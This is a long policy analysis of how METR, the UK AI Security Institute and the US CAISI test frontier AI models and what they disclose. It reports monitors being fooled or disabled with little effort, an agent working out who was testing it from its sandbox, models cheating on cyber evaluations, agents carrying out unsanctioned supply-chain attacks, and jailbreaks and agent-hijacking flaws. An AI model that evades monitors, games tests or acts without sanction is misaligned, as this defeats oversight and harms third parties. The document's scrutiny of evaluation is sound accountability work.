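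This happened to some extent in 2025, when METR published only its final review, with a footnote on how many issues earlier drafts had contained. In 2026, METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March. It then removed two significant and six minor issues from its updated review and listed them in an appendix. METR published the original and updated reviews together and recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026).

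In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's chapter on automated research. Anthropic had based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

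METR called this a significant issue in its original review. In the updated review, it reported no problems with how Anthropic had presented the evidence, because it expected the company to correct the mistake. Someone who read only the updated review could easily have missed that Anthropic had misreported its main evidence on a question of catastrophic risk. METR published both reviews, which gave Anthropic credit for the correction and kept the original mistake on record.

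Anthropic still had a general veto over this review, yet it made no redactions and let METR publish its finding that the evidence was inadequate. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress criticism. But METR also agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use. No lab with a veto had yet had to decide whether to let a reviewer publicly call its model dangerous.

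The May review also exposed a gap in the four tests. A lab can do very well in a review of its redactions if it leaves sensitive material out of the report from the start. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on redactions, because the chapter contained none. The chapter instead summarised evidence that Anthropic had never put into the text, such as the survey and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence out. It had made the same exception in March for facts from private correspondence.

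### The Frontier Risk Report

In the same month, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because the report did not assess a particular model before its release, METR could choose its own dates, and it designed the exercise so that it could do it again periodically.

The law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought. The labs also answered a detailed questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used them and how the labs monitored them. METR prepared the private reports, got the labs' approval to disclose some non-public facts, and then wrote a public report of more than 300 pages about all four labs.

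METR concluded that the labs' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

None of the four labs had a right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its previous arrangements. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the labs a draft as a courtesy and told them it was not asking for approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

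By then, the labs had already used their main power, which was to choose which private facts METR could include. METR could state any conclusion, but it needed permission to publish much of the evidence. This is better than a veto, because a lab can weaken the case for a worrying conclusion by withholding evidence but can't stop METR from stating it.

Some unflattering evidence was cleared for publication. METR reported that its researcher inside Anthropic had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Charnock and colleagues note that in one case, changing a single setting hid an agent's activity from the monitoring system. METR also wrote that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might for an AI agent that reasons in text.

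The public also learned facts about model design that no customer could have discovered. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of the four labs' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down in its chain of thought. METR could publish this without describing any lab's architecture. METR said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

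### What METR left out

In other respects, readers were told less than in METR's reviews of Anthropic. The labs could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement.

METR addressed the redactions in a single statement for the whole report instead of marking each one. It wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, none of the additional information the labs had redacted was important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the labs had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, with no sign in the text that anything was missing.

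Many readers will want to know more than a statement like this covers. Suppose a lab had removed the fact that it took three weeks to notice a malfunctioning agent. METR might reasonably decide that this fact didn't change its conclusion about whether agents could sustain a rogue deployment, perhaps because it had stronger evidence on the same point. But the lab's customers would want to know, and so would a legislator considering a deadline for reporting incidents. If the report had marked the removal, as Anthropic's sabotage reports do, they could at least have asked the lab what was missing.

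Anonymising a fact creates a different problem. If METR wrote that one of the four labs had a weak monitor, readers couldn't tell which lab it was and would also suspect the three with good monitors. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. That probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also withheld the information that an investor or customer choosing between them would most want.

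METR also acknowledged that in some cases it had left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It listed this, along with a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, among the ways its relationships with the labs had affected its work. A careful author might leave out such a claim about anyone, and it's hard to know how much difference the omissions made. If METR dropped weak claims only when they were unflattering, readers got a slightly kinder picture of the labs than the evidence supported, even though every sentence in the report was true.

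Charnock and colleagues cite the unmarked removals as a reason for firmer commitments about what evaluators will disclose. They think such commitments matter more than longer reports.

### Leaving without a trace

The pilot agreements also let each lab withdraw for any reason until it approved the first piece of its non-public information for the report. If a lab withdrew, the public would not learn that it had taken part. METR prepared its private reports before the labs gave this approval, so a lab could apparently read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

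A hypothetical example shows how this could distort a published report. Suppose 100 labs join an assessment and 20% of them have a serious safety problem. Half of those labs leave silently once they see their results. Only 5% of the others leave, perhaps because of a legal dispute or a staff shortage.

| Hypothetical labs | With a serious problem | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the assessment | 20 | 80 | 100 |
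| Leave silently | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Appear in the published report | 10 | 76 | 86 |

Ten of the 86 labs in the published report (about 12%) have a serious problem. Even if the report is accurate about every lab, a reader who took these labs as typical would think serious problems were little more than half as common as they are.

If the evaluator announced the exits, the public would learn much more. Ten of the 14 labs that left (about 71%) have a serious problem, so a customer who knew only that a lab had left would have good reason to ask questions. With silent exits, the customer can't distinguish that lab from one that refused to join or was never invited.

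These figures depend entirely on the assumption that labs with a problem leave more often. If 5% of each group left, 20% of the labs in the report and 20% of those that left would have a problem, so the departures would not skew the report. But a lab that has just read a damaging private report has more reason to leave than one that has read a good one, so some difference seems likely. The real report has only four labs, which is too few to estimate the size of that difference.

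Announcing exits would also be unfair to some labs. In the example, four of the 14 have done nothing wrong but would still look guilty. Labs might behave differently if they knew their exits would be public. Some with a problem would stay and accept the bad publicity, which is the purpose of the rule. Others would foresee the embarrassment and never join, so METR would have no private findings to give them. The 71% is therefore what outsiders could infer if labs behaved as they do under silent exit, not a forecast of what would happen if exits were announced.

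An evaluator can't easily solve this by saying when nobody has left. Its silence after a later round would then reveal that somebody had.

### Why METR accepted these terms

METR wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the labs, and gave the silent exit as an example of how this dependence had shaped the pilot's design. Its defence was, in effect, that without such concessions there might have been no report. METR did not claim that the pilot held the labs firmly to account, but it stood by its conclusions and said the labs had given it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators had received.

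Letting companies withdraw privately was plausibly defensible in a first attempt. METR was asking four competitors to share information about unreleased models, and none of them had to agree. A lab's lawyers may find it easier to approve an experiment if the company can leave before anyone hears about it. If the alternative was no report, the public was better off with this one, even if it contained less than METR knew.

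But the same argument would justify almost any concession, and outsiders can't check it. All four labs might have joined without the silent exit METR offered. A reader who commented under METR's announcement raised a more basic problem, which is that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That imbalance remains after a successful pilot, and a lab that joined once on easy terms has a reason to expect them again.

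METR said that future assessments should have clearer standards for what the labs disclose to the assessor and to the public. Its agreement with Anthropic in the autumn set some of these standards for one company, giving it no veto and allowing redactions only in fixed categories.

In assessments of several labs, evaluators could adopt a term from METR's reviews of Anthropic earlier in the year, which let the evaluator announce at the start that a lab was taking part. A lab could still withdraw before publication, but people would notice its absence. The exit clause that Charnock and colleagues describe would have much the same effect, since the evaluator would disclose the purpose and dates of its work even if the lab blocked the findings. With either change, the evaluator would probably lose some participants, but readers could tell which labs had withdrawn and which had never joined.

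## Testing and reporting by the UK AI Security Institute

METR gave the labs easy terms because any of them could have refused to take part. The labs can also refuse the UK AI Security Institute. Although it is part of the British government, no British law lets it demand access to a model, so it tests what the labs agree to share.

### A government body without powers

The government set up the institute in November 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its first staff came from an earlier taskforce, which the government had given an initial £100 million. DSIT said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would not regulate companies, decide whether they could release a model, or certify any model as safe. Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government said it would ask them to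 give the institute access too.

Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. They also warned that the institute never endorses a model as safe and can't release all its results, because they often contain sensitive material.

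The institute is independent of the labs but not of ministers. In October 2026 it was one of the bodies that issued the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), on the government's plans for AI risk. METR doesn't have to worry about embarrassing a minister, but it also answers to no elected body, whereas ministers answer to Parliament for what the institute does.

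### What the published agreements disclose

The government has published memoranda of understanding with three labs, but they contain very little about testing. The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February. Its only clause on testing commits Anthropic and the institute to continue their joint research on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, is more tentative, providing that the two sides "may" develop a new programme for sharing technical information.

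Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (December 2025) promises access to models. Google DeepMind is to give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months. The company will also share information about their abilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is speeding up.

None of the three documents specifies whether the institute gets a model without its safeguards, how long before release it gets the model, or whether the lab can remove anything from a report. All three are voluntary and not legally binding, but they allow for separate binding agreements. If such agreements exist, they probably contain the confidentiality terms. As a result, the British public knows more about what METR can publish on Anthropic than about what its own government can publish.

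Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the institute that December. According to the company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), Google DeepMind will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two sides will publish joint reports. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists similar terms, along with research on monitoring the chain of thought. Joint publication suits this research because both sides want better monitoring, but it would be much less suitable for a critical report on Google's own models, since Google, as a co-author, could object to any sentence.

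Most of the text in the three published memoranda covers subjects other than testing. Google DeepMind may lend engineers to government departments and will explore a version of Gemini for them. OpenAI may join the government's plans for new AI infrastructure. The department responsible for testing these companies was therefore also seeking them as suppliers and investors. Google's memorandum states that signing it will neither help nor harm the company in competing for contracts. That addresses procurement, but a minister who wants a lab to invest in Britain still has a reason to avoid a public dispute with it.

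### The access the institute wants

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute published in October 2024, lists what the institute needs from labs to test models well. The institute asks for a helpful-only version of each model as well as the version the lab plans to release. It also wants to be able to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, talk regularly to the staff who know it best, and see the results of the lab's own tests. The list doesn't show that every lab provides these things.

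The institute also explained that it plans its tests in three tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If they suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two working with the model by hand. The most thorough tests, which can include trials with human volunteers, take several weeks. By these timings, the few days the institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 were enough for the automated tests but little else.

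To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts its report before the model arrives. The draft includes the methods and the kind of headline claims staff expect to make. This also protects the results a little, because staff can't easily change their methods to suit a lab or a minister once they see the scores. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, though it admitted that nobody yet knew how to define "similar".

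### Secrets on both sides

In the institute's founding paper, DSIT argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. If a model gives advice on making a chemical weapon, a private evaluator can check it against published chemistry. A government specialist may also know from intelligence reports where real attempts have failed, and so whether the advice would have helped. The two could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the advice is dangerous.

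The institute develops some of its cyber tests with government security specialists and has worked with others on chemical and biological risks. According to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), its advisory board then included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. None of the private evaluators discussed so far has similar government connections.

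But classified knowledge also makes the results harder to share, even with the lab. The institute wants labs to guarantee that they won't log its tests. A lab that kept the questions could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the logs would also show what the government worries about. The institute tries to tell a lab enough to fix a problem without revealing its full methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to disclose findings that might involve national security. A lab might therefore be told that its model is dangerous without seeing all the evidence, a position similar to that of readers of a redacted METR report.

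The institute's rules for protecting the labs' secrets resemble METR's. It gives each main company and each pre-deployment test its own codename. It divides staff into groups with different access and uses a named list to control who belongs to each. It also follows government procedures for commercially sensitive information and regularly hires or assigns people to try to break into its systems.

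Codenames that hide information from people may not hide it from a model. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, its running list of posts, describes an experiment from April 2026 with an open-source agent called OpenClaw. Staff put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and took some precautions to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An unreleased model that could identify its testers in this way might behave better as a result.

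The institute is much more open about its tools. In spring 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running tests on language models. Inspect gives a model tasks and tools, records what the model does and grades the result. That November the institute added dozens of ready-made tests, and Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading developers were using the software. In 2026 it released Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did during a long test, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough.

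Outsiders can use these tools to run the same kind of test on any public model, and can check the code for mistakes. They can't see the institute's private questions, which would soon end up in training data if published and would then no longer be useful for testing.

### Five models named after colours

The institute published its first detailed results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. The report covered five models from major labs, which the institute called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use.

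The institute disclosed quite a lot about the tests. Staff asked the models more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and several models did about as well as people with PhD-level training. The strongest models solved more than half of a set of 83 hacking puzzles designed for high school students, but made little progress on 12 designed for university students. On short software tasks, the models labelled Purple and Blue succeeded 20% to 40% of the time. No model completed a task that would take an expert more than four hours.

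The safeguard results were the most worrying. Under simple attacks, every model whose safeguards the institute tested answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. One model, Green, answered up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions without any attack.

The institute sent each developer detailed findings on its own model, so Green's developer knew about this weakness. Even users who had read about it had no way to know that Green was the model they were using. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) also pointed out that outsiders did not know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

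The colour labels mainly prevented comparisons between companies, since the models were already on sale and there was no unreleased product to hide. METR later avoided comparing the four labs in its Frontier Risk Report in much the same way. Withholding the names may have been a fair concession in the institute's first year, when it had nothing else to offer in return for cooperation. But the public lost a lot, because customers can't act on a finding that some popular models have weak safeguards without knowing which ones.

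By then, the institute had also tested at least one frontier model before release. Its May progress report mentioned the test but did not name the model or give any results.

### The joint reports of 2024

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their institutes would develop tests together, share information and exchange staff, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly published two long technical reports on named models.

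The US and UK institutes published their report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. The report describes their methods in detail and explains how they calculated uncertainty. The institutes acknowledged that they had probably missed ways of improving the model's performance and bypassing its safeguards because they had access for only a limited time.

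The American institute published biology results from LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without extra tools, the model did worse than human experts on every kind of question except reading data tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute, which has its own private biology questions, said it was withholding all its biology findings but gave no reason.

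The institutes were also careful about attacks on the model's safeguards. The contents page lists one only as "Known Attack #1". This secrecy is easy to defend, because publishing an attack's name and success rate would encourage people to use it. The complete silence on biology is harder to assess, because readers can't tell whether the findings were dangerous to publish or merely unimpressive.

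The second report, on OpenAI's o1, came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. It dropped the tests of safeguards and had no British section on biology (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). On cyber, the British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 that it or its partners had developed privately. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. o1 solved 79% of the challenges at the level of a technical person with no security training, while the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next level up, both solved 46%.

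The institutes got these scores from an early version of o1 that made mistakes in using tools and formatting its answers, and lacked some of the released version's safeguards. They adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but wrote that a version better suited to using tools might do better. ARC had faced much the same problem with GPT-4 in 2023. Unlike the overview of OpenAI's GPT-4 document, the institutes' report put the warning on the first page.

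In the American half of the cyber tests, specialists from two US agencies, including the National Security Agency, read records of what the models had done and judged how realistic the tasks were. The published report gives the scores on the public challenges, where o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%. Expert judgements about what a model could do in a real attack are probably more useful to a government than those percentages, and are much harder to declassify.

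### Pooled trends and named results

The institute took a different approach in December 2025 with its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of its evaluations. By pooling results, it could use tests it had never published individually. Legislators need to know how fast abilities are growing, and they can see that from a trend, but they can't see which lab is responsible. If four labs made their models harder to misuse and a fifth lab's models became easier to misuse, the average could still improve, and readers wouldn't see the fifth lab's decline.

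In 2024 the institute's published results did not identify the companies whose models it had tested, but by spring 2026 it was also publishing results for named models. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Soon afterwards it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of these simulations from start to finish.

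This openness has mostly been about cyber. The institute's list of posts to late October 2026 also has alignment results for named models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. It has no post devoted to what a named lab's model can do with biological or chemical weapons, so the policy of November 2024 seems to have held on that subject.

A named model's published score depends partly on what the institute chooses to count and how much computing power it lets agents use. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It had also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear and how fast frontier capabilities seem to advance. Outsiders can challenge the institute's choices only if it publishes them with the score.

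The institute can report more freely on open-weight models because anyone can download them, and it needs no lab's permission to test them. The public can therefore expect its frankest reports to be about these models. For example, it has compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models by name, and concluded that they were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

### What happens to the weaknesses it finds

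Results from testing safeguards are unusually dangerous to publish. In 2025 the institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI says the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses to it. The public received only an outline of the work. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the work was voluntary, that OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deep access to their systems, and that one aim was to help the labs make those systems more secure.

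It makes sense to tell the lab first, because a way around a safeguard is useful to criminals until the lab blocks it, and sometimes afterwards on other models. Security researchers usually report a software flaw privately, give the company time to repair it and then publish. The institute has explored with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre how far this practice suits AI. It does publish some research on attacks, including an automated technique, announced in February 2026, that defeated the best-defended systems.

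The published outlines of the GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent tests showed that outside testing had found real problems, but not how serious they were or how many remained. The institute could have given numbers for both after the repairs without helping an attacker much, though OpenAI would probably have liked that less.

In July 2026 the institute described another kind of test, in which its staff try to get past the monitors that labs use on their own agents. METR had done similar work at Anthropic a few months earlier. The public can't inspect these monitors, so evaluators' reports are almost the only outside evidence of whether they work.

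### Reports on agents that misbehaved

In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. It also described its response. On 1 October it set out the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 23 October it published a further investigation and named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model responsible. Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

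The institute had a strong reason to keep quiet, since the agents had acted from inside its own tests. It still published three times in three months, which is good evidence that it will disclose an embarrassing fact. But it was investigating itself, and it decided what to include.

On 28 September the AI Security Institute published an evaluation that appears to follow from the incident. The institute found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's previous models.

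This was much more open than in May 2024, when the institute used colour names for models. It now named the model and its developer, OpenAI, and compared the model unfavourably with OpenAI's earlier ones. The institute had no legal power over OpenAI and worked under unpublished terms.

### What freedom of information law protects

The institute is part of the government, so it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone can request information it holds, including the missing biology results, whereas METR's readers don't have this option. But several of the Act's exemptions would probably apply.

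Section 43 protects trade secrets and other information whose release would be likely to harm a company's commercial interests. The institute would have to weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 protects information that someone else gave the government in confidence, if the provider could sue for breach of confidence over its release. It has no separate public interest test, although a court can consider the public interest when deciding whether there was a breach. Section 41 clearly fits a lab's internal documents but fits the institute's own test scores less well, because the institute produced them. A lab might still argue that the scores reveal information it shared in confidence.

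Section 24 exempts information that the government needs to withhold to protect national security, again subject to the public interest. Section 23 exempts anything that came from, or relates to, bodies such as GCHQ, with no public interest test. The institute's main advantage over METR is that it can draw on the intelligence agencies, but the more an evaluation does so, the less likely the public is to see it.

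The institute may refuse to confirm that it holds the information if confirming it would itself cause the harm. Such a refusal would conceal an unreleased model, as a codename does. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal. This takes months, and the lab may have replaced the model by then.

### Should testing be compulsory?

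In 2024 the government planned to establish the institute in law. Ilott and Leung wrote that this would help give it the power and independence it needed, and would make clear to developers how they should work with it. In 2026 the institute still relied on the labs' goodwill, and in September it became clear that this might not be enough.

According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

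How much access the institute had lost in between is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes the announcement as a resumption, after the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the US. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the new evaluations followed work with both the US government and the labs, so US consent seems to have mattered. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

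On 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued for compulsory access to AI models. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of statutory powers for such access among ten gaps in Britain's protections. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit a release.

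The committee's plan would keep the regulator separate from the institute, which would continue to supply technical evidence. This answers one of the better objections to giving the institute its own powers. Labs now let the institute's staff switch off safeguards and talk to engineers, partly because the staff help them find problems and can't punish them. If the same staff could fine a lab or block a launch, the lab's lawyers would want to attend the meetings. Even with a separate regulator, labs would know that the institute's evidence could reach it, so they would be somewhat more cautious than they are now.

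The wider objection is economic. The Conservative government that founded the institute argued that regulating too early or too broadly could damage innovation in such a fast-changing field. In October 2026, Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks likewise warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reports that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the US and China on powerful AI, but is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Britain has few frontier developers of its own to regulate, and may fear losing the access it has.

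The government's position is somewhere in between. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers are considering changes to a cyber security bill that would require organisations to report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticises the lack of new powers, a timetable or obligations on developers. The proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI agents attack, not to the companies that built the agents.

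A British law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1 anyway. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but a lab that had to choose between obeying the British and American governments would probably obey the American one and give up its British customers for a while. The threat of a sales ban would be stronger for models that a lab already plans to sell in Britain, and weaker for those it uses only inside its American offices.

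Compulsory access also wouldn't determine what the public sees. None of the committee's ten headings is specifically about publishing the institute's results. Unless the bill covered publication too, the institute could have a legal right to access every frontier model sold in Britain and still withhold its biology findings.

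## Testing and reporting by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

US government testers have had early access to leading models since 2024. They have no more legal power to require this access than their British counterparts do, and the public has learned less from their work.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan, and reported that the UK institute had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, but it has done most of its work under its earlier names.

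### What the agreements contain

CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a memorandum of understanding. According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would research with the companies how to test for risks and reduce them.

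Access after release is useful because labs keep changing their models. A lab may connect a model to new tools or loosen a filter that annoyed customers, and tests run before release would not cover either change.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identifies these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives no details of what changed, but it does mention some terms:

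- Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards.
- CAISI can test models in classified settings.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part.
- CAISI can assess models after release and do other research with the labs.

Classified testing is the term that a private evaluator could least easily copy.

None of these agreements appears to be public in full, so outsiders don't know how long CAISI gets with a model, whether a lab can block a report, or what either side must do if a test goes badly. The American government has described some of the testing, but the British government has gone further and published its memoranda with three labs.

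It soon withdrew some of the description too. By 21 May the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, CNN reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they completed an executive order on AI, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing models in the meantime.

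### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gave no breakdown of this total. It might include several tests of the same model, or quick checks as well as long studies, so it is a poor guide to how many models CAISI has examined closely.

The table lists the main publications that outsiders can use to learn about this work.

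| Publication | Date | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Joint report with the UK institute on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 | Detailed results for a named model |
| Joint report with the UK institute on OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | Detailed results for an early version of a named model |
| Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | After the renaming of June 2025 | How a Chinese developer's models compare with American ones |
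| Notice about security work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Autumn 2025 | That both labs fixed problems, with details left to the labs |
| Guidance on statistics and on systems already in use | By June 2026 | How to test and monitor models, without results for a lab's unreleased models |
| Draft guidance on "uplift" | November 2026 | How to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities |

The two joint reports are the only ones in the table that give detailed results from early access to a partner's model. If each covers one evaluation, they account for less than 5% of the total. CAISI may have reported every test in full to the labs and other agencies, but the public can't check that.

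If a lab keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders may never learn that it exists, let alone that officials found something wrong with it. When a lab releases a model, by contrast, it usually publishes a system card, which may at least mention the government's test.

### Why a Chinese model is easier to write about

There are at least two reports on partners' models and at least one on DeepSeek's, so the number of reports alone doesn't establish that CAISI writes more about Chinese models than about its partners' models. Counting models would give a different impression, because the DeepSeek evaluation covered several at once. The dates are more informative, since both joint reports came out under President Biden, while CAISI published the DeepSeek evaluation under President Trump, after it had taken on a more openly competitive role.

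DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI and the UK institute can test them and publish the scores without anyone's permission, as they could with an American open-weight model. But CAISI depends on OpenAI for access to the company's unreleased models, and competitors might learn from a score alone how much the next product will improve.

CAISI's instructions also favour reports on foreign models. When the government renamed it in 2025, its new tasks included looking for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said CAISI's areas of focus included tracking US-China competition and supporting the adoption of American AI.

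The DeepSeek evaluation suited those aims. CAISI found that the Chinese models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took this as proof that "American AI dominates". The results may still be right, since the UK institute, which has no stake in American dominance, later found a newer DeepSeek model several months behind closed models on cyber tasks. But a commerce secretary is happy to publish a report in which his own country's models do better, so a report that an American lab's safeguards were weak would be a better test of CAISI's independence.

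### The weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent

Labs have made some of CAISI's findings public. In 2025 CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unreported weaknesses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of the agent for the length of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day, according to Whittaker's summary of the company's account.

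The problem was serious because people let an agent use websites where they have logged in, so someone who controlled the agent could act in their name. The quick repair is the clearest public evidence that a CAISI test changed a product, but it doesn't show that the test delayed or stopped a release.

CAISI and the UK institute also attacked several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. Whittaker reports that Anthropic changed the design of its safeguards as a result.

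NIST confirmed that both labs had improved their security because of CAISI's work and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. This let the companies choose how to describe the government's findings about them. They were fairly candid, though it is easier to be candid about a weakness that has already been fixed. A lab that had decided not to fix a problem would have little reason to publish a similar post.

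### The halt in June 2026

CAISI's freedom to publish shrank as the White House took more interest in AI and hacking. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could exploit weaknesses in software. An early draft of Trump's executive order would have asked companies to share such models up to 90 days before launch, but some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days. In May, Trump put off signing the order because he thought it could be a "blocker", Gold and Holmes reported.

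The version of the executive order that Trump signed in June asks for up to 30 days of access. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* explains that participation is voluntary and that AI companies have considerable influence over which models the process covers. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the order was meant for models with a big jump in cyber capabilities, not every new version.

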